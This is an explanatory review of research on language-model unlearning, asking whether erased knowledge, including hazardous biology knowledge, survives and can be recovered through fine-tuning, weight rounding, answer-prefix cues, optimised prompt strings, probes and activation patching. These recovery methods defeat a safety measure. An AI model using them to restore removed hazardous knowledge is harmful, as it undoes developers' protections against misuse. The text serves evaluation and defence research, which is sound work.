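Stimulation can also have lasting effects. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* describes mice that no longer recognised a mouse they had met, and so spent more time exploring it than a familiar cagemate. Two days after the researchers reactivated the labelled cells with light, the mice explored both animals about equally, which suggests that they recognised the other mouse again. The researchers propose that the reactivation may act as a "learning-like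 event". If so, the mice's later recognition depended partly on what they learned during the stimulation, although they could only have learned what the labelled cells still represented.

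## Language models: removed knowledge that returns after fine-tuning

When unlearned or ablated knowledge returns after fine-tuning, the training may have restored access to knowledge that the weights still held, or it may have taught the knowledge again. Stimulating a mouse's memory cells raises the same problem, because it can teach the mouse something new while reviving the old memory. To tell which happened in a language model, researchers have to control what the fine-tuning data contains and ask what the same training would do for a model that never had the knowledge.

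### What the unlearning methods change

Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the retain term. It raises the loss on the forget set, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Gradient ascent has no stopping point, because cutting p from 1% to 0.01% raises the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Training therefore keeps making improbable text even less probable, and this damages other abilities that depend on the same weights. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) warns that the updates can grow until the model collapses.

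Doshi and Stickland measured this damage in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024). They used gradient ascent to remove biology knowledge from a model called Zephyr, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other subjects. Its perplexity on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, still rose from 7.9 to about 2 billion.

A variant called negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the harm by scaling each update in proportion to

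p^β ÷ (p^β + p₀^β)

Here p is the current probability of a whole forget-set passage, p₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting. When β is 1, this factor starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.01 once the passage is 100 times less probable, so the updates nearly stop.

To train a model on false answers, Deeb and Roger wrote a statement for each wrong option of every question, such as that the World Health Organization was founded in 1949, and trained the model on all of them in the ordinary way. This makes the wrong answers more probable, so they compete with the right one. In their tests, this method lowered accuracy less than gradient difference or RMU did.

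RMU acts on the numbers inside the network. Let h(x) be the activity at one chosen layer when the model reads a text x, h₀(x) the activity there before unlearning, and u a fixed random pattern, scaled by a number c. RMU lowers

‖h(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set

RMU's forget term pushes the activity towards the same meaningless pattern when the text concerns the forbidden topic, and its retain term keeps the activity unchanged for other text. On the forbidden topic, later layers then receive noise instead of their usual signal. RMU trains only some of the layers, so many of the weights that could hold the knowledge never change. On the biology task, RMU raised Zephyr's perplexity only to 10.3.

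### Pruned concepts that came back

Ablation deletes parts of the network, so it should be harder to undo. *Dissecting Large Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots) proposed using it for unlearning, by removing the neurons (single units of the network) that matter more to an unwanted ability than to the model's overall performance.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested whether an ablated concept returns after retraining. They fine-tuned three small models to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the original task. The table gives average scores across all kinds of name, where 1 is perfect.

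| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After two passes through the data | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's score for location names fell by 95% and recovered quickly. But the ablation had removed half the network, and the model's score for all names fell by about as much (96%), so the damage was not specific to locations. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did far more harm than removing the location neurons, which suggests that the location neurons were not very important to the task in that model.

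In DistilBERT, location names reappeared mostly in earlier layers. Before the ablation, the last layer had 22% of the neurons that responded most distinctively to locations and layer 4 had 14%, adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. After retraining, the last layer had 9% and layer 4 had 20%. In GPT-2, the largest of the three models, these neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers after retraining. The evidence on DistilGPT2 is harder to interpret because Lo and colleagues give two figures for its last layer before ablation, 26% and 7%.

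The neurons that took over had often already responded to related words. One neuron in DistilBERT had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, it responded to "Egyptian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but caution that the link is uncertain.

A primed neuron could make relearning easier without storing the concept. The retraining used the same labelled sentences, with 7,140 marked locations, that had first taught the models the task. The models had originally learned it in three passes, so two more passes could have taught it again. A fairer comparison would remove the same neurons from a model that had not yet learned the task and measure how quickly it learned.

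### Training on some facts and testing others

Recovery training can accidentally reveal test answers. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used passages about Harry Potter from an earlier benchmark to retrain a model that had unlearned the subject. The passages at least partly answered five of the ten test questions. If the model had then answered those five correctly, it could have been either remembering the answers or using what it had just read.

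Deeb and Roger tested the model on held-out facts so that retraining would not teach it the answers. They divided the forget set into five parts, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. This works only if the facts are independent. Hinton and Sejnowski's small network similarly recovered two words that had been left out of its retraining.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

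- *Years*: major events of the twentieth century and the years in which they happened.
- *MMLU*: exam questions in ten broad categories that share little information. The model retrained on four categories and took its test on another.
- *WMDP-Deduped*: questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, after the removal of those that overlapped or tested skills.
- *Random Birthdays*: the invented people and birth years described earlier, which the model learned by fine-tuning just before unlearning.

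Most of the experiments used Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a model that has lost a fact should fail on it in any format. They measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

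Both accuracies are for the held-out facts. On the three sets that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for each of gradient difference, false answers and RMU. This figure covers unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. For example, if the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 61.6% and regained about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. The accuracies also have a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points. Neither issue changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge had survived.

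A more serious worry is that the retrained facts may not be independent of the tested ones, since real facts are seldom as unrelated as random birthdays. A model that relearns the dates of many events might guess other dates better. Deeb and Roger couldn't check this against a model that had never learned the real facts, because their model had learned them in its original training. Still, better guessing seems unlikely to bring accuracy so close to its original level, especially when the model was retrained and tested on different exam subjects.

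Stronger unlearning did not prevent the knowledge from returning. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy fell to 25% on the retain set, which tests knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten years.

The random birthdays gave a different result. They were again recoverable after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or false answers. Accuracy on the held-out birthdays must therefore also have been below 35%, close to the never-trained control's 31.2%. Similar retraining recovered most of the birthdays in the earlier case, where they were only hidden, so its failure here is reasonable evidence that these two methods removed most of them.

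Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues observed in a 2023 study of fine-tuning on artificial tasks. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so this could explain why it does so little to older knowledge. For the same reason, testing an unlearning method on newly taught facts can make it look more thorough than it is.

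However, a low recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge was removed. Retraining on some facts helps recover others only if one change to the network hides them all. Deeb and Roger expect that their test could miss remaining knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a different place. The test also doesn't work for a general skill such as programming, which has no separate facts to hold out.

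### Recovery from unrelated text

Some researchers retrain models on text unrelated to the forgotten facts, to avoid teaching those facts again. Doshi and Stickland made Zephyr and a version of Llama 3 unlearn biology, then trained both on general web text. The table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions.

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web text |
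|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 65% | 7% | 65% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 65% | 10% | 60% |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 70% | 12% | 71% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 70% | 14% | 70% |

The models reached these scores after 1,000 training steps (single updates of the weights), but Doshi and Stickland report that 100 steps were enough for full recovery in most cases. General web text includes some biology, but so little training is unlikely to have taught the models enough to pass a biology exam. Zephyr's recovery after gradient ascent is the most striking, because that model had almost completely lost the ability to predict ordinary text.

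All four scores after unlearning are well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models were often failing to choose an option at all. When Zephyr did answer after gradient ascent, it was right 47% of the time, which implies it answered only about one question in six. Training on any normal text might restore the ability to give an answer. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning adds a filter against certain questions and leaves the information in place.

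In 2025, Klochkov found a similar recovery after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, the requests and good replies that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. The model, a version of Llama 2, had learned a set of BBC news articles by fine-tuning. Klochkov unlearned some of the articles with a method that changes the model gradually to limit damage to its other abilities. The scores for questions and for reproducing the text measure how closely the model's words match the correct ones, and general knowledge is the percentage of exam questions it answers correctly.

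| Model | Questions about the articles | Reproducing the text | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.2 | 56.3 | 40.0 |
| After unlearning | 40.2 | 12.3 | 33.2 |
| After instruction training | 58.1 | 14.3 | 40.8 |
| Never trained on these articles | 33.1 | 21.8 | not tested |

Instruction training restored about three-quarters of the lost score on questions about the articles, although the training data are unlikely to have covered the same news. General knowledge returned at the same time, so part of the original loss was probably a general difficulty in answering questions. The never-trained model's results limit how much that difficulty can explain. This model answered questions about other articles as well as the original model did, but scored only 33.1 on these. Instruction training, which it had not received, might have raised its score somewhat, but probably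 not to 58.1.

The model recovered very little of the articles' exact wording. It may have lost the wording, or this kind of training may not help with recitation. After unlearning, the model reproduced the text less well than one that had never seen it, which suggests that the method suppresses the wording, in addition to any it removes. Klochkov's result also differs from Deeb and Roger's with random birthdays. The models learned both sets of facts through fine-tuning, but most of the knowledge of the news was recoverable, so recently learned facts are not always easy to remove.

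### The role of sentence form

It is not obvious what unrelated training text has in common with the forgotten facts it can bring back. Yoon and colleagues found that text on a closely related topic had little advantage when they trained on every set for the same number of steps. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that recovery is strongest when the topics are close, but those results came from training sets of different sizes, compared after different numbers of steps. In the Harry Potter test, even training on "lorem ipsum", the garbled Latin that designers use as filler, brought the model's answers about as close to its original ones as training on text about Harry Potter did.

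Yoon and colleagues proposed that the sentence form of the retraining data matters more than its topic in bringing back unlearned knowledge. They tested this with a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as place and date of birth. They retrained one group of models on other questions about the same ten authors, and another on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same wording as the test. In one comparison, after 23 steps, the success rate was 80% for models retrained on the same wording and zero for those retrained on the same authors. A control model that had learned about only the other 190 authors stayed at zero with both kinds of training, so neither kind taught the missing names in a usable form.

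The comparison does not fully separate the effect of sentence form from the effect of direction. Training questions about the same authors gave the name and asked for a detail, while the test gave details and asked for the name. For example, one training question stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is one of the details the test gave when asking for the name. Questions about different authors matched the test in both direction and wording. The reversal curse could therefore explain why training on questions about the same authors failed.

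Another experiment separates form from task more clearly. After a model had unlearned a review article about two enzymes, Yoon and colleagues wrote two sets of nonsense for retraining it. One kept the article's sentences but replaced the key terms, so that, for example, caravans shared a "basilican" motif. The other imitated the test questions but asked about music and stars. Retraining on the altered article restored almost all of the lost performance after about 24 steps, while the imitation questions restored much less. However, the test had only five questions, and the altered article still named one of the enzymes, so it kept some of the topic.

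Sentence form could matter because the chance of a correct answer depends on both its wording and its content. Let q be the chance that the model begins its answer with "The full name of the author is", and k the chance that it then gives the right name. If it never gives the name in any other way, its chance of success is q × k. Suppose unlearning cuts q from 0.95 to 0.02 and leaves k at 0.9. Success falls from about 86% to about 2%, although the model's knowledge of the name has not changed.

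Gradient ascent could easily have this effect. The answers for the ten authors use much the same wording, so the updates against that wording add up, while the updates against ten different names do not. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on the wording and the names separately and found that unlearning suppressed the wording more. Training on other authors' names would then restore q for all ten forgotten authors at once.

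This explanation predicts that a model will give the name if someone else supplies the start of the answer. Yoon and colleagues tested this by adding the answer's wording up to the word "is", with no further training. The unlearned model then completed about 90% of the names correctly. At least for these names, unlearning had produced an access deficit, because the names were still in the weights and the model had mostly lost the usual way of starting the answer.

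Shared sentence form cannot explain every recovery. In Doshi and Stickland's experiment, recovery was almost complete even though the web text did not resemble multiple-choice biology questions. RMU also suppresses knowledge differently, by disturbing a layer's activity. Fine-tuning may undo several kinds of suppression, in some cases by restoring a familiar wording.

### When knowledge stays away

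*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies unlearning by whether relearning restores the forget set and whether the retained knowledge collapses as well.

| | Relearning restores the forget set | Relearning does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge survives | Common | The goal, but very hard to achieve |
| Retained knowledge collapses | Common | Common |

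Xu and colleagues tested two models with six to seven billion weights. After a single round of unlearning, the losses were usually mild and reversible. One form of gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to as low as 66.2%, and one pass of training on that set brought it back to about 77%. After many unlearning requests in succession, performance could collapse on everything. Relearning reversed this collapse when the unlearning settings were moderate, but not when they were harsher.

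The recovery from total collapse shows that a model's failure to answer is poor evidence of what its weights store. Xu and colleagues explain that small changes near the model's output can ruin its answers while activity in earlier layers stays almost unchanged. But their main relearning test used the forget set itself, so some of the recovery could be new learning. Training on retained or unrelated data also helped the model recover, though more slowly, which is better evidence that knowledge had survived.

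"Irreversible" has a limited meaning here too. Xu and colleagues used no more data for relearning than the model had been made to forget, so a model that did not recover the knowledge might have recovered it with more training or a different kind of training. They report one case in which the targeted knowledge did not return while other knowledge survived, and call it "seemingly irreversible".

Several developers have tried to build unlearning methods that withstand fine-tuning. One from 2024, RepNoise, adds noise to a model's internal activity on harmful material. Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model on part of the material and tested it on the rest. After they searched widely over training settings, its accuracy matched that of the original model after the same training. A less thorough search could have made the defence look successful.

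Yoon and colleagues based a defence against relearning on their explanation of it. Before unlearning, they rewrote the questions about each author in many ways, so that gradient ascent could no longer succeed by suppressing a single form of question. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on other authors' names no longer brought back the forgotten names. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the authors it was meant to remember, partly because it needed fewer steps to forget the others.

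That retraining used the old style of question, which no longer resembled most of the questions in the forget set. A harder test would vary the retraining questions in the same way. The test that supplied the start of the answer is more convincing, because the answers had kept their original wording. With the rewritten questions, this prompt recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later, so the defence had affected the names themselves as well as the wording around them. It may have removed the names or suppressed them more deeply.

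In the title of a 2025 paper cited by *TULIP* (2026), Wang and colleagues claim more broadly that their approach makes unlearning "resilient even to unanticipated downstream fine-tuning". This resilience would help prevent misuse, but a method can achieve it by making the model harder to train, without removing the knowledge.

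## Language models: knowledge found without further training

If an unlearning method makes a model hard to fine-tune, fine-tuning becomes a poor test of what knowledge remains in the model. Other tests do not train the model, so they cannot add the answer to its weights. But a hint used in such a test may contain part of the answer, and activations copied from the original model may contain nearly all of it.

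### Reworded questions and cues

A reworded question gives a model almost no new information, since it asks for the same fact. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) checked how well such tests detect knowledge. They compared 30 models that had learned facts about invented authors with 30 that had not, and calculated how often a randomly chosen model with the facts would outscore one without them, where chance is 0.5. Paraphrasing the test raised this figure from 0.72 to 0.83 when models were scored on how closely their replies matched the right answer, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.71 when they were scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer. A new wording can avoid a blocked phrase, but it can also be harder for a model that knows the fact.

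Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, made three models unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare, then put five solved questions on the subject in front of each test question. With these examples, the unlearned models answered between three fewer and two more of 25 questions correctly. The opening words of the answer were a far better cue in Yoon and colleagues' test, probably because they restored the wording that unlearning had suppressed, while solved questions are a more general hint.

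A computer search can find stronger cues, but it must be given the answer. Peleg and colleagues adjusted a string of 20 tokens over 500 steps to make the model more likely to begin its reply with the first eight tokens of the correct one. The string could therefore contain the answer itself. The reported success rate was 100% for many of the unlearned models but zero for the unmodified models, from which no knowledge had been removed. The zeros may mean that nobody ran the search on the unmodified models. Either way, the success rate does not measure how much knowledge survived.

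### Lower numerical precision

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer possible values to save memory, a step they call quantisation. With N bits, the values lie one step apart:

step = largest weight, ignoring its sign ÷ 2^(N−1)

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give an example in which the largest weight is 200. The rounded values are then 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 4. At 4 bits both values round to 0 and the change disappears, but at 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 4.7. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounded values, a change of 1 alters 4% of the rounded weights at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits.

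Unlearning usually makes only small changes to a model, because developers want to protect its other abilities. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, peaks at 0.00001 or less in common unlearning benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.

Zhang and colleagues trained language models to forget BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that protect other knowledge, the models still showed an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. The table gives scores on questions about the news articles.

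| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Unlearned, gradient difference | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Unlearned, NPO with a penalty for changing other answers | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |

Rounding hardly changed the retrained model, so it does not improve the answers of a model that lacks the knowledge. Simple rounding also uses only the unlearned model's own weights, so any knowledge it recovers must already have been in them. Recovery by rounding is therefore unusually clear evidence that the knowledge was suppressed.

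Some of the gain could be a general recovery, since the gradient difference model also improved on knowledge it was meant to keep, from 34.2 to 47.7. A general recovery cannot easily explain the results on the novels. For a model trained with one form of gradient ascent, the score for continuing a passage word for word rose from 13.0 to 75.6, which is 89% of the original model's score at 4 bits. The retrained model's score stayed at about 14.

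Later methods try to make larger or better-placed changes. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate but updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set, which cut the recitation score at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4. But when they combined this approach with gradient difference, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports better results at 4 bits from freezing the original weights and concentrating the unlearning in a small set of added weights, which the developer merges with the originals before rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the failure to "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change in the weights undoes the forgetting, and describes a way to adapt both the unlearning and the rounding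 to avoid them.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method's score on the news questions rose from 19.4 to 28.8 when the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits. Some knowledge apparently came back, though a retrained model scored 35.4 after the same rounding. Even if a method's score does not rise after rounding, the knowledge may still be stored, because a large change to the weights can hide knowledge without removing it.

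### Probes and their controls

Researchers can also look for an answer in the model's internal layers. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to the activity in an earlier layer. A probe is a small classifier, or sometimes a text generator, that researchers train on this activity while leaving the model unchanged.

The final step of a language model shows why the output can hide what the layers contain. It gives every possible token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

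pᵢ = e^sᵢ ÷ (sum of e^sⱼ over all tokens j)

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the activity carries a fact only in a direction that raises all scores equally, the fact has no effect on the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, use this to prove that the internal activity can contain any amount of information about a fact even when the output contains none. They also ran experiments to see whether this happens.

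Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate text-generating probe on each layer, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. One test question was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. One correct year could be a guess, but they report substantial leakage on three benchmarks. The unlearning method RMU had looked secure when earlier researchers used simple probes to choose among multiple-choice answers, but the text-generating probes recovered much more.

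A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activity, but not that the model can use it. A powerful probe may also supply part of the answer itself. In Llama 2, one of the models in these experiments, a probe the size of the model's final step has about 131 million adjustable weights. Such a probe cannot pass a test on held-out facts just by memorising answers, unless the training facts reveal the held-out ones.

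A control model that was never trained on the knowledge in question is just as important. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that probes could still identify a forgotten class of inputs after unlearning, even when the model's accuracy on it had dropped to nearly zero. But probes could also identify that class in a model retrained without it. This can happen because features learned for other classes may be enough to identify the missing one. For example, a network that has learned to recognise cars and ships may respond to wheels and metal edges, which is enough to separate trucks from cats once the probe's training supplies the label "truck".

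*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applied seven unlearning methods to an image classifier and compared the results with the original model and a retrained one. Several methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but a probe could still find the class easily. The paper treats probing as a useful but incomplete check of how close a model is to a retrained one. Probes are more convincing for arbitrary facts, such as the year of a party, because general features should not help a model that was never trained on those facts.

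Another control is to train the probe on scrambled labels. If it learns random answers about as well as real ones, its success reflects the probe's own capacity. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model to defeat the probes as it unlearned, so passing them is weak evidence of erasure. After a relearning attack, the model scored 19% lower on questions about the news it was meant to forget than one trained with a rival method designed to resist such attacks, a fairly modest improvement.

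### The geometry of activations

Peleg and colleagues looked for suppressed knowledge without training a probe. They gave the model a question with its answer, then the same text with the names replaced, so that "Harry Potter" became "Alex Ryden" and "Hogwarts" became "Crystal Academy". Subtracting one pattern of activity from the other should leave what is specific to Harry Potter. They divided these differences into ten batches, averaged each batch, and scaled the averages to the same length. One of their measures of scatter is

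scatter = 2 − 2c

where c is the average cosine between the ten directions. Scatter is 0 if they all point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The idea is that knowledge of a subject pulls different questions about it in a common direction.

Peleg and colleagues tested ten models with 2 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA families. In all ten, the differences for 96 questions about Harry Potter were less scattered than those for 100 questions about invented authors. The gap was large in the smallest Gemma model (0.22 against 1.32) but tiny in one Qwen model (1.12 against 1.15). The size of the effect also depends heavily on the analysis. It was 18.9 standard deviations when they chose the layer that best separated the subjects, 3.0 at a fixed depth, and 0.74, which was not significant, in a check on the number of batches.

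It is doubtful that the measure detects knowledge. The models answered only 4–32% of the "known" Harry Potter questions correctly, and the text they processed already contained the answers. A simpler explanation for the result is that the Harry Potter questions keep replacing the same few names, while the questions about invented authors involve many different ones. Repeating one substitution should produce similar differences even in a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that replacing names could create artefacts of this general kind.

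The results after unlearning are no clearer. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and compared the geometry with the success of four attacks for recovering knowledge. More scatter correlated with less success from solved examples (−0.51), but related measures of spread correlated with more success from the searched strings (+0.45) and from adding patterns to the activity (+0.48). None of the measures predicted the success of the fourth attack, which is meant to detect whether a model was trained on a text. Only the correlation for solved examples was both significant and stable when the researchers left out one model at a time, and those examples had restored almost no knowledge.

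Gradient ascent even reduced the scatter in Qwen, from 0.53 to 0.28 for Harry Potter, though the model no longer produced any correct answers. The test for successful forgetting was also weak, since it required a score below 0.10 on the forget set and the unmodified models already met that in five of nine cases. The geometric measure may still prove useful, but for now neither a high nor a low value shows whether knowledge survives.

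### Changes to internal activity

Changing a model's activity can show whether the model uses what a probe finds, but the change may add outside information. A very small change adds little. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied a small network in which an output stays at zero until its signal passes a threshold set by a bias. Restoring that bias from a saved copy partly brought back a suppressed feature. The bias is a single number and could not have contained the feature, so the network must still have held it. When training could also alter the network's internal representation, restoring the bias could have no effect.

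Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activity as it runs. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) derived such patterns from a second model that had unlearned facts about different authors, so the patterns carried the general effect of unlearning but not the missing facts. At the strength that worked best, adding them in the middle and later layers recovered over half of the performance lost on the English forget set. This resembles Yoon and colleagues' retraining on other authors' names, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

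Activation patching copies internal activity from the original model into the altered one as both process the same text, then lets the altered model finish the calculation. Parameter restoration puts some of the original weights back into the altered model. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used both methods to find which components had stopped a model from answering.

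Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which many researchers consider the main store of facts. The output of the MLP is

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The value vectors, v, are weights, and each favours certain words. The coefficients, m, depend on the text and set how much each vector contributes.

Hong and colleagues made two seven-billion-weight models unlearn ten familiar concepts each, such as Star Wars. They then restored one component at a time in five neighbouring layers and compared the model's token scores with the original's:

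recovery = 1 − (error after restoration ÷ error before restoration)

In a stricter version, they kept the other components in their unlearned state.

| Restored component | Recovery | Recovery in the stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention activity | Over 0.4 in deep layers | About 0.08 and 0.2 in the two models |
| Coefficients in the last few layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
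| Coefficients and attention activity | Over 0.9 | – |

Restoring attention seems to have worked mainly by correcting the coefficients in later layers. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve knowledge but left the knowledge in the value vectors intact.

The high recovery from restoring the coefficients is better evidence that the value vectors survived, at least in the last layers, than the failure to recover anything by restoring the value vectors. Restoring a value can recover nothing even when unlearning has badly damaged it. Suppose a coefficient of 1 multiplies a value of 10, and unlearning reduces them to 0 and 2. Restoring the value gives 0 × 10, which is still 0. Restoring the coefficient gives 1 × 2, a recovery of only 1 − 64/100, or 0.36, because the value is still damaged.

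But those coefficients come from the original model as it answers the same question. By the last layers that model has largely computed the answer, so the patch may simply make the altered model say "Hogwarts". The altered model could then produce the word without any knowledge of why it is correct. The engram experiments had a similar problem, because the label determined which cells the light activated. Patching the same coefficients into a model that had never learned the subject would show how much the patch supplies, but Hong and colleagues do not report such a test.

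Lee and colleagues reverse the direction and include this kind of control. They copy activity from the unlearned model into the original just before it produces the answer, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. They then do the same with activity from a model that never saw the forget set. For each layer,

erasure = fall with the unlearned model ÷ fall with the never-trained model

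with values limited to between 0 and 1. A weighted average over the layers gives 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if the unlearned model's activity is no more useful than the never-trained model's. The original model may supply some of the answer itself, but it does so in both cases.

Lee and colleagues checked the scale on models with one billion weights, trained without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set. These models scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively. The measure also distinguished models with the facts from those without them slightly better than the logit lens did (0.97 against 0.93). It requires a comparison model that was never trained on the facts, which is easy to make for invented authors but very expensive for knowledge from a model's original training.

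### Comparison with cueing in patients

Giving a model the start of an answer is much like giving a patient the first sound of a word, and a misleading cue is a useful control in both cases. Patching could use the same control. If activity copied from a question about Star Wars makes the model give the Star Wars answer to a question about Harry Potter, the patch itself is supplying the answer.

A patient who says "tiger" after hearing "t" has used their own knowledge to produce the word, but a probe that reads "2005" from layer 28 of a model shows only that an outside decoder can find the year. However, researchers can repeat a test on a model without the practice effects or tiredness that complicate testing patients.

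### When every test finds nothing

The same model can show knowledge on one test but not on another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a researcher who stopped at 8 bits would have concluded that rounding recovers nothing. Someone who tested RMU only with multiple-choice probes would have missed what the text-generating probes revealed.

Testing more facts with the same method cannot show that knowledge has been completely removed. If a method recovers none of 100 randomly chosen facts, there is 95% confidence that it would recover fewer than about 3% of similar facts. But this limit applies only to that method, and Deeb and Roger's definition of complete removal covers every possible method. For example, a developer could train a model to give a fact only after a particular password. Without the password, even probes might find nothing, because the activity that carries the fact would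 not occur.

A negative result is still informative if the test has found knowledge that researchers deliberately hid. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a model is hiding a fact, and the test detects hidden facts 90% of the time with no false alarms. Finding nothing should reduce their confidence to about 29%. A second test that looks for the same kind of trace would reduce it much less, because it would probably miss the same cases. The 90% detection rate was measured on facts that researchers hid, and unlearning may hide facts differently.

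## Language models that fail in one language or input type but not another

Asking the same question in another language or through another input type is a simpler test than probing or patching, and it works on models whose weights are not public. A model that has unlearned a fact in English may still state it in Turkish, much as some bilingual patients can name a kettle in only one of their languages. But models that have not undergone unlearning also answer some questions correctly in one language and not in another, so a tester needs to know how large these ordinary gaps are before attributing a difference to unlearning.

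### Facts that models give in only one language

The actor Tobias Meister usually voices Brad Pitt in German dubs, a fact that is well known in Germany and hardly mentioned elsewhere. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built a test from facts of this kind. They found Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, had a language model write questions from them, and translated the questions into the other 11 languages. After human checks, 384 questions remained.

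The test gives two scores. Overall success is how often a model answers a question correctly both in the article's own language and in another language. The transfer score is how often the model answers correctly in another language when it also does so in the article's own. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the article's own language.

| Model | Accuracy in the article's language | Overall success | Transfer |
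|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |

Even the best of these models missed about a third of the facts when the language changed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but size alone may not be enough. In the Qwen 2.5 family, transfer rose quickly as models grew to 14 billion weights, but another fivefold increase in size added only about seven points.

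Transfer was much better between languages that share a script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 100% (German to Indonesian) to 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese). Indonesian is unrelated to German, but both use the Latin alphabet. Transfer also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time, while facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

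Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Telling it to use what it had learned in other languages barely changed its transfer score (62.3% to 64.4%). Naming the right language raised the score to 70.0%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 75.8%. The name of a language contains very little of the answer, so the gain from naming it is good evidence that some of the failures were access deficits. The gain from adding the title is weaker evidence, because a title can contain the answer. For example, the article behind the Brad Pitt question is about Meister, so its title is the answer.

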